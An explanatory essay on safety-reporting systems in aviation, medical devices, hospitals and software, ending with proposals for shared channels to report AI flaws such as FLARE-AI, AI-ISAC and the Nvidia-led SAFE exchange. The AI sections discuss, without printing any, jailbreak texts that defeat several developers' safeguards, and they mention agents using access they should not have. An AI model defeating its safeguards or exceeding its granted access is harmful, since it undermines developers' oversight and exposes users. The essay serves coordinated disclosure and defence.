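Aviation, medicine and software all have neutral bodies that collect safety reports. These bodies differ in what they can promise the person who reports. Most can't order anyone to fix a problem, and in aviation this was partly deliberate.

### The near miss before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. All 92 people on board died. The controller had cleared the flight for its approach about 44 nautical miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The aircraft hit the mountain at about 1,675 feet.

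Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline, which an old NASA newsletter names as United, had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew reported it because their company had started a programme in January 1974 that promised not to punish pilots for what they reported. United reviewed the approach with several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly, and decided it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control. In a notice that went to its own crews but not to TWA's, United reminded pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

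United also spoke to the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The usual account, in which the warning never left one company, omits this. United's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles and follow the aircraft on radar when they had time. Flight 514 got its clearance 14 miles farther out than that.

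TWA had also written to the FAA itself in July 1970, warning that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous because pilots and controllers might understand them differently. The FAA promised a study. That December it issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but it cancelled the notice six months later. The US Air Force had been raising a similar question since 1967. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB found that the evidence did not support their testimony.

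The organisation that could change the procedure for every airline had received a clear warning four years before the crash. United's report might have added an account of a crew actually making the mistake, which TWA's letter lacked. But pilots and controllers had little reason to volunteer such accounts. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept unsafe conditions to themselves for fear of punishment, and the FAA had no formal system for reporting such problems.

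### NASA's reporting system

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, under a programme it announced in May 1975. It soon recognised that people would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over anyone's licence, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 15 April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

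Suppose an airline pilot misreads a clearance and descends too low, but nobody is hurt. She sends NASA a form describing what happened. An analyst removes anything that could identify her and keeps the details that matter for safety. NASA returns the part of the form with her name on it, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported.

That date can help protect her from a penalty. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the report against her, but it may still learn about the descent another way, such as from radar, and find that she broke a rule. Even then, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can show that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not reveal a lack of competence, and must be the first the FAA has found against her in five years.

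The 10-day limit gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly, since they often don't know yet whether the FAA noticed. So some reports probably come from people who mainly want the protection, but that does little harm if the report is accurate.

This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports, with the name attached, to the NTSB and the FAA, and it sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. Protection is therefore strongest for a near miss like United's, while a pilot who reports a crash has none.

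When a report suggests a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to deal with it. Past alerts concerned ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and a failed autopilot part on a Boeing 747. NASA does not verify the reports. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, the organisations it alerts investigate and decide whether to act.

In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. More than half came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 266 came from controllers. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual number as more than 10,000 reports a month and the total since 1976 as over 2.3 million. Reports that do not lead to an alert can still be useful, because NASA publishes many in a searchable database and reprints some in a monthly newsletter.

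These numbers are good evidence that people in aviation trust the system. They can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose what to report, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The best examples of its effect are rules, such as the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. NASA says its reports contributed considerably to that rule, but the FAA had to make it because NASA could not.

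If the system had existed in October 1974, an alert to the FAA might not have saved Flight 514, since the FAA had held TWA's letter for four years. An account of United's near miss that reached TWA's pilots directly would have been more likely to save it.

### Medical devices: separate duties for hospitals and manufacturers

Reports to NASA are voluntary, but American law requires reports about medical devices. Manufacturers have had to report since 1984. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005) explains that Congress added hospitals in 1990 to make the reporting more complete. The FDA both receives the reports and regulates the devices, so it is not a neutral recipient.

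The table follows FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. "Hospital" includes nursing homes and outpatient clinics but not doctors' offices. Each deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused | Manufacturer, or FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device | 10 working days |
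| Hospital | A malfunction that caused neither | Nobody, though it may tell FDA | None |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
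| Importer | A malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

Hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports of deaths and serious injuries.

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, runs too fast. If the patient dies, the hospital has to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer, so the FDA should hear about it from both the hospital and the manufacturer. If the patient is seriously injured but survives, the hospital has to tell only the manufacturer. The hospital has 10 working days to report the injury, and the manufacturer then has 30 days to tell the FDA, so the FDA may lawfully hear about it more than six weeks after the hospital did. Many manufacturers report late, which makes the delay longer.

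If a nurse notices that a pump is malfunctioning and stops it before it harms the patient, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer would have to report the malfunction if it knew, but it may never find out. Near misses are therefore the events the FDA is least likely to learn about, even though they may provide the same warning as a death.

Hospitals get some protection, because nobody can use a hospital's device report as evidence in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false.

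When the FDA learns that a medical device is dangerous, it can order the manufacturer to stop selling the device and warn its users. It can then order a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard, though most recalls are voluntary. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, explains that a recall doesn't always require hospitals to stop using the device or send it back. Sometimes the manufacturer corrects it where it is.

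### Patient safety organizations

Much of the harm in hospitals involves no faulty device. For example, a nurse may give the wrong drug because two packages look alike. The hospital should work out how this happened and tell other hospitals, but a written analysis of its mistakes could be very useful to a lawyer suing it.

To address this, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals and other providers send such analyses to a patient safety organization. These organizations study reports from many providers and advise them on how to prevent a repeat. Reporting is voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps the official list, which excludes health insurers and, in general, bodies that license or regulate hospitals. The FAA separated reporting from regulation in the same way when it had NASA collect safety reports.

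The act makes this material confidential and privileged, so people suing the hospital generally can't obtain it or use it in court. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting to the organization in good faith. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or excuse the hospital from reports that other laws require, such as those on medical devices. In a criminal case, a judge can release the material under strict conditions after reviewing it in private.

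Hospitals and patients have disagreed over which records the privilege covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not withhold incident reports that state law required it to make, even though it had placed them in the system it used for its patient safety organization. A hospital unsure how its state's courts would rule might understandably write less down.

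Critics object that the privilege may prevent an injured patient from ever seeing the most honest account of what went wrong. Supporters answer that nobody would have written that account without the privilege. Both could be right, depending on how much the fear of lawsuits deters people from reporting.

Some evidence suggests that fear is not the main obstacle to reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital staff had left 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in October 2008 out of their hospitals' own reporting systems. The most common reason was that staff did not think of the event as something to report. A legal privilege can do little about that, and an event that a hospital never records can't reach a patient safety organization. In 2025 the same office reported that hospitals had failed to capture half of the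 harm to Medicare patients in October 2018. This suggests progress, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable, and neither shows what patient safety organizations contributed.

The inspector general also asked hospitals about the organizations, and reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one and that nearly all of those found it valuable. About 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent further harm. These are opinions from hospitals that chose to take part, so they are weak evidence that patients were safer. Sharing across the country has also been slow. The national database that the act provided for first published data in 2019, 14 years after the act passed.

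A patient safety organization can tell a hospital that other hospitals have stopped confusing two drugs by storing them apart. It can't make the hospital do the same, and confidentiality rules normally prevent it from telling the public which hospital keeps confusing them.

### Software: a flaw in many products

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has helped people report software flaws since 1988. It is most useful when one flaw affects many companies. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a small program that opens image files, and 40 companies have built this program into their cameras, phones and printers. The researcher could write to the program's maker but would probably not know who the 40 companies are.

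If the researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC, its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They can decline if the flaw is minor or they are too busy. If they accept, they contact the program's maker and set a publication date, typically 45 days after their first attempt to contact the maker. They help the maker develop and test a fix. They also help notify companies further down the supply chain, so that where possible those companies get the fix privately before the public hears of the flaw. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows a draft of its notice to the maker and the researcher.

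If the maker never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the 40 companies itself, sends the maker a reminder, and publishes anyway. Some companies may be able to switch off the image feature or replace the program. Others will have to tell their customers about a flaw they can't repair.

CERT/CC has followed the 45-day default since October 2000. It publishes sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires something difficult, such as changing a technical standard that many companies share. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter deadline would not speed up repairs, because many large companies already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that if CERT/CC kept quiet until a repair existed, frustrated researchers would publish on their own to force the company to act.

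Publication is the only real pressure CERT/CC can apply, and it carries a risk because attackers read the notices too. But the deadline means a company can't keep a warning from the public by ignoring it. CERT/CC also invites companies to add their own statements, and it publishes those that dispute its assessment.

This process can still fail in a large supply chain. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists differing disclosure policies and unknown companies further down the chain among the common problems. If a forty-first company uses the image program without telling anyone, it will learn of the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

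The researcher gets less protection than a pilot. CERT/CC will withhold the researcher's name from the companies on request, and it gives public credit to researchers who want it. But it can't stop a company from suing someone who broke its terms of service to find the flaw. The researcher gives up little in return, because they can publish at any time, although CERT/CC decides when its own notice appears.

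### The CVE programme's funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw its own number, so that companies exchanging warnings know they mean the same flaw. Security tools and official warnings around the world use these numbers. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the programme with money from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

In April 2025 MITRE warned that this funding was about to run out. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add nothing to it after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). MITRE expected a lapse to harm national databases, security products and emergency response. CISA extended the contract late on the night before it was due to lapse, so the programme never stopped (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025).

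The extension lasted 11 months. In January 2026 the programme's advisory board heard that there would be no funding gap in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cited sources who said CISA had moved the programme from leftover money to a protected part of its budget. Outsiders can't easily check this because the contract is secret. Minutes from the CVE Board (2026) show that a board member asked again to see it at the January meeting and was refused.

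The scare encouraged others to prepare alternatives. Some board members helped set up a CVE Foundation to explore ways of running the programme without depending on a single government funder. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has launched its own system of identifiers. A second system is a sensible precaution, but CVE exists to prevent confusion over names, and two systems could give the same flaw two names.

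Congress may write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law through the annual defence bill, under a plan described in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, but the programme nearly stopped because of one contract, so it probably needs slightly firmer rules for its funding.

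### The Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to tell anyone about a flaw in their software (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

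According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a repair or other corrective measure becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. A router company that learns on Monday morning that criminals are using a flaw in its product must therefore warn the authorities by Tuesday morning, even if it can't yet explain the flaw.

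The company reports once, through an ENISA website that was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to the national computer security team in the country where the company has its main base, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. In exceptional cases, it can delay this for good security reasons, for example if wider sharing might help attackers before a repair is ready.

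The manufacturer must also tell affected users. If it fails to do so in time, the national team can tell them. CERT/CC can publish too, but it has no guarantee that a company will tell it anything.

The new duty to report a flaw applies only once attackers have exploited it. If our researcher finds the flaw in the image program before any attacker does, the maker doesn't have to report it under these rules. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to organisations that support open-source software, but only as far as they are involved in developing the products. The act's full product rules, which include a duty to repair vulnerabilities without delay, do not apply until December 2027, so for 15 months the act requires companies to report exploited flaws but not to fix them.

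### Who can compel a fix

| | Aviation | Medicine | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else | Devices: hospitals, manufacturers and importers. Other harm: hospitals and other providers | CERT/CC: usually researchers. EU: manufacturers and some open-source organisations |
| Must they report? | No, for reports to NASA | Devices: yes, for the events listed above. Patient safety organizations: no | CERT/CC: no. EU: yes, for exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
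| Who receives the report | NASA | Devices: FDA, the manufacturer or both. Other harm: a patient safety organization | CERT/CC; in the EU, national security teams and ENISA |
| Protection for the reporter | NASA removes names. The FAA waives penalties for many inadvertent violations reported within 10 days | Devices: limits on using a hospital's report in private lawsuits. Patient safety organizations: confidentiality and legal privilege | CERT/CC: anonymity towards the company on request, but no protection from lawsuits |
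| Who must act on it | Nobody, merely because NASA sent an alert | Devices: the manufacturer must assess complaints and report onwards. Patient safety organizations: nobody | CERT/CC: nobody. EU: the manufacturer must inform users now, and repair flaws from December 2027 |
| Who can compel a fix | FAA | Devices: FDA. Hospital care: mainly state licensing bodies and Medicare | US: no agency has a general power over software makers. EU: national market authorities, from December 2027 |

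NASA, the patient safety organizations and CERT/CC gather warnings that a regulator might never receive, and pass them to people who could use them. None of them can ground an aircraft, close a ward or make a company fix its software. If they had that power, they would probably lose many of their reports. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA partly because NASA can't take away their licences.

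Aviation gets around this because NASA can send the FAA an alert without the pilot's name, and the FAA can then change a procedure for every airline. But the FAA doesn't have to agree with the alert, and NASA has no rule like CERT/CC's that makes a problem public after 45 days, whether or not it has been fixed.

American software has the opposite arrangement. CERT/CC has a deadline, but no regulator behind it has a general power to order repairs. CISA can protect the government's own computers by ordering federal civilian agencies to install a repair or disconnect a product, but it can't make the manufacturer produce the repair. If the maker of the image program still hasn't answered on the 45th day, its customers will learn that their cameras are unsafe and may have no repair to install.

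## Attempts to build a common recipient for AI warnings

An attack that works on one developer's AI model often works on others, so an AI flaw, unlike the flaw in the image program, can affect many companies that share no code. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Whoever finds such a flaw has to tell each developer separately. The paper presents a system, also called FLARE-AI, that is meant to let that person file a single report.

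### Why AI flaws are harder to pass on

A flaw in an AI model can be harder to reproduce than a software bug, because the model may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence, and a developer who tries the request once and gets a refusal may wrongly close the case. The organisers of a public test of AI flaw reporting at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference asked participants for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes.

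Repairs are also harder to confirm. A developer can train a model to refuse the known wording of an attack and still miss a rephrased version. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", as quoted in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. His point holds for a tendency in the model itself, but less for a fault in the surrounding software, which a company can patch as usual.

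A report can also be dangerous. A public notice about a router can name the faulty version without explaining how to attack it. But a method of defeating a model's safeguards may be a single paragraph of text, and developers need the exact words to reproduce the problem. Anyone else who obtains those words can use them. If a flaw causes an image generator to produce sexual images of children, the evidence may be illegal to possess or send.

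### From a proposal to a website

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending the software industry's disclosure methods to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a note by one of the three, describes the proposal as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE numbering system for machine learning. The note acknowledges that the paper left out the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process.

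*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, went further by proposing a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone it concerned. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the centre as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws.

FLARE-AI provides the form and the routing, but it is a website, not a staffed centre. It leaves the organisations that receive reports to check them and negotiate with developers. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026.

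Suppose a researcher finds a passage of text that makes five developers' models answer questions they would normally refuse. Four of the developers run their models on company servers, and the fifth has published its model's weights. The researcher first answers questions on FLARE-AI about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up advice on which authorities to contact. The researcher answers yes only to the question about malicious use, so the site treats the finding as a vulnerability.

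The researcher then names the five models, describes the flaw and chooses the kinds of harm it could cause. The form can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The optional fields include steps for reproducing the flaw, statistical evidence, session identifiers that help a developer find the conversation in its logs, and the researcher's plans to publish. Organisations that receive reports said they need to know about publication plans to decide what is urgent, but of the 12 existing channels, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about them.

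At the end, the site creates a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the answers. The researcher can change the list, or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports. It can send developers the full technical details while sending incident databases only what is suitable for the public, which reduces the danger of sharing the exact text.

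Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the site opened, the demonstration delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. They did not name these organisations. Developers that advised on the design had not necessarily agreed to receive reports. One confirmed recipient is CERT/CC, which will put the reports through its usual process for software flaws and can give them CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

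The designers have published no figures on the form's use. They tested early versions by asking security researchers to report flaws the researchers had already found, then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. These tests are decent evidence that people can complete the form. The designers left for future research whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### The researcher's legal position

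Before sending a warning, a researcher has to consider whether the tests broke any developer's terms of service. According to Stanford HAI's article, the 2025 proposal called for protection from account bans as well as lawsuits. A ban can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit, and it costs the company almost nothing.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have programmes that reward people for reporting certain flaws. These programmes usually set rules for good-faith research, and a researcher who follows them can reasonably argue that the company authorised the test. That argument is weaker for tests outside the programme's scope. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's programme as focused on security flaws in ChatGPT and in the interface that software developers use. Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content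 elsewhere. Anthropic's programme for model safety was open only to people it invited. Many programmes exclude bias and misinformation.

The researcher in the example therefore faces five sets of rules, and one developer may reward a test that another forbids. Sending one report to all five also reveals the tests to every developer, including any whose terms the researcher broke. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, as do only three of the 12 channels in the survey, but a developer could probably still identify the researcher's account by searching its logs for the text. A common form makes reporting easier but not safer, and a safe harbour would protect the researcher only from the developers that offered it.

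### A government coordinator for dangerous capabilities

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, but a model without flaws can still be dangerous because it has become very good at something. In June 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a separate system for such cases in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Dual-use capabilities can both help and harm people, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software.

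Under this proposal, developers and others who discover such a capability ("finders") would send evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the danger. The institute wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements for dual-use capabilities. The proposal also included voluntary channels for reports from outside government.

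The proposal would have worked well for an evaluator who found, a week before release, that a model could help with biological weapons, because the report would have gone straight to officials. But the proposal built on the reporting duties in President Biden's AI order, which has been revoked, and the newer state laws mostly cover incidents, not capabilities found in tests.

The closest thing to a common recipient is a federal group that the White House announced in July 2026. It brings together AI developers and companies that run essential services so they can share software vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer whose model finds a flaw in hospital software can now report it to the group. The group may not handle warnings about what a model itself could do next.

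Experts also doubt how well Gold Eagle, the federal programme for coordinating the response to such flaws, will work. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that they think the government has oversold the programme, although it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

### The American information-sharing centre

In July 2025 the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and water companies already use such centres to warn one another about cyberattacks. The AI-ISAC would let companies and agencies share threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports involving AI systems.

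In February 2026 the plan was still a memo awaiting a decision. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that he knew of no launch date and that officials wanted to avoid copying what companies already had (Nextgov (2026), *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). CISA's role has since become less certain. The White House left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force, and experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

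The centre would also depend on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats, partly by protecting them from some lawsuits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the administration's plans for AI rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible. In November the law was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If it lapses, company lawyers will have more reason to advise against sharing information.

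A bill in Congress would create a different federal recipient. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST, the US standards agency, support voluntary reporting of AI flaws and develop a national database of them. The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as the FLARE-AI paper, so reports written for one could probably go to the other.

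The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* presents the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, but the bill's text also provides for reports from universities and civil society. It gives them no safe harbour and does not require developers to answer a report or fix anything. NIST would have three years to tell Congress how the programme was working.

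### What developers tell each other

Developers could share warnings without a new public body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A private arrangement suits the most sensitive details, such as the exact text of an attack, because only a few companies receive them.

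The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell how often members use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing between competitors, but private exchanges would be hard to detect. A researcher who reports a flaw to one member can't count on the others hearing about it, and developers outside the forum aren't entitled to the information.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would include many more companies. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by Nvidia, published the plans in August 2026. Members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly and study the causes together. Muncaster reports that no single company would control the findings. Krell expects the near-miss reports to be the most useful, because companies rarely publish an agent's failed attempts to get past a restriction.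 In August SAFE was still a draft, and the alliance was inviting proposals on it.

### One finding, sent everywhere

The table follows the researcher's text through each channel. Nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

| Channel | What can happen | Where the warning stops |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's own form | The developer tests the text and adjusts its safeguards | At that developer, unless the researcher files four more reports |
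| FLARE-AI | One report names all five developers | At any developer that has not agreed to receive reports, unless the researcher sends the file personally |
| CERT/CC | Staff contact the developers and can publish a notice | CERT/CC may decline the case, and can't order a repair |
| Frontier Model Forum | A member that has the report can tell other members | At developers outside the forum |
| California's incident portal | State officials may read the report | With the officials, since no harm has occurred and the law doesn't make them warn anyone |
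| Federal group for software vulnerabilities | Members share flaws that AI has found in software | Probably at the start, because this flaw is in the AI models |
| AI-ISAC, NIST database, SAFE | Each could collect the report | None was operating when officials or sponsors described the plans in 2026 |

The researcher's best choice for now is probably to send the report to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI and also directly to all five developers. An evaluator might do much the same. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce treats "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat safeguards very broadly, as security vulnerabilities and promises developers advance notice of them. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

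Suppose all five developers reply. The four with hosted models can block the text within days, though a rephrased version may still work. The fifth can improve only its next model. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would put pressure on any of the four that had done nothing. But publishing the exact text would help anyone who wants to misuse the fifth developer's current model, which can never be fully repaired.

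CERT/CC could publish a notice that names the affected models but leaves out the text. Companies that host the fifth model could then ask for the details privately and add filters. This would work reasonably well as long as someone checked who was asking. A website can't make that judgement, which is a good argument for the staffed centre described in the 2025 proposal.

### Objections to a common recipient

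A collection of unrepaired flaws would be useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but it also makes it easy to send the same report to a dozen organisations, any of which could leak it. The designers acknowledge that attackers might target such a system. A sensible precaution would be to send everyone a short description first and give the dangerous details only to those who can use them for a repair. This would slow some repairs slightly, but the delay seems justified for the most dangerous flaws.

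Easy reporting can also produce too many reports. Security researchers told FLARE-AI's designers that reports with only small differences in the prompt or the model's answer could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. This would help with duplicates but not with reports that are wrong. The form doesn't require reporters to say how often the flaw occurs, so a recipient may have to run many tests to find out whether a report describes a real weakness or one strange answer. Requiring that information would save recipients time, but it would discourage an ordinary user who saw something alarming once. It would be better to accept reports with or without it and test the well-documented ones first.

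Another objection is that AI already has too many reporting channels. The 12 in the survey require between 7 and 53 pieces of information and classify flaws inconsistently. There are other channels too. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing sharing centres instead of creating an AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because it runs one of those centres, but the argument has merit for attacks on banks or hospitals, which already know whom to call. It is weaker for a flaw in a model that all of these industries use. FLARE-AI tries to avoid adding to the number of separate channels by converting its reports into formats that existing ones accept, but if few of them connect to it, people reporting flaws will have one more form to fill in.

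None of these recipients could force a developer to act. They may not need that power themselves, but NASA's reporting system is backed by the FAA, and no comparable agency can order all five developers to repair their models. The threat of publication is also hardest to use when the flaw is a piece of text that anyone could copy. A law would help even if it only required developers to accept reports from a recognised coordinator, reply by a fixed date and say whether they had reproduced the flaw. The researcher would then at least know which of the five had received the warning.
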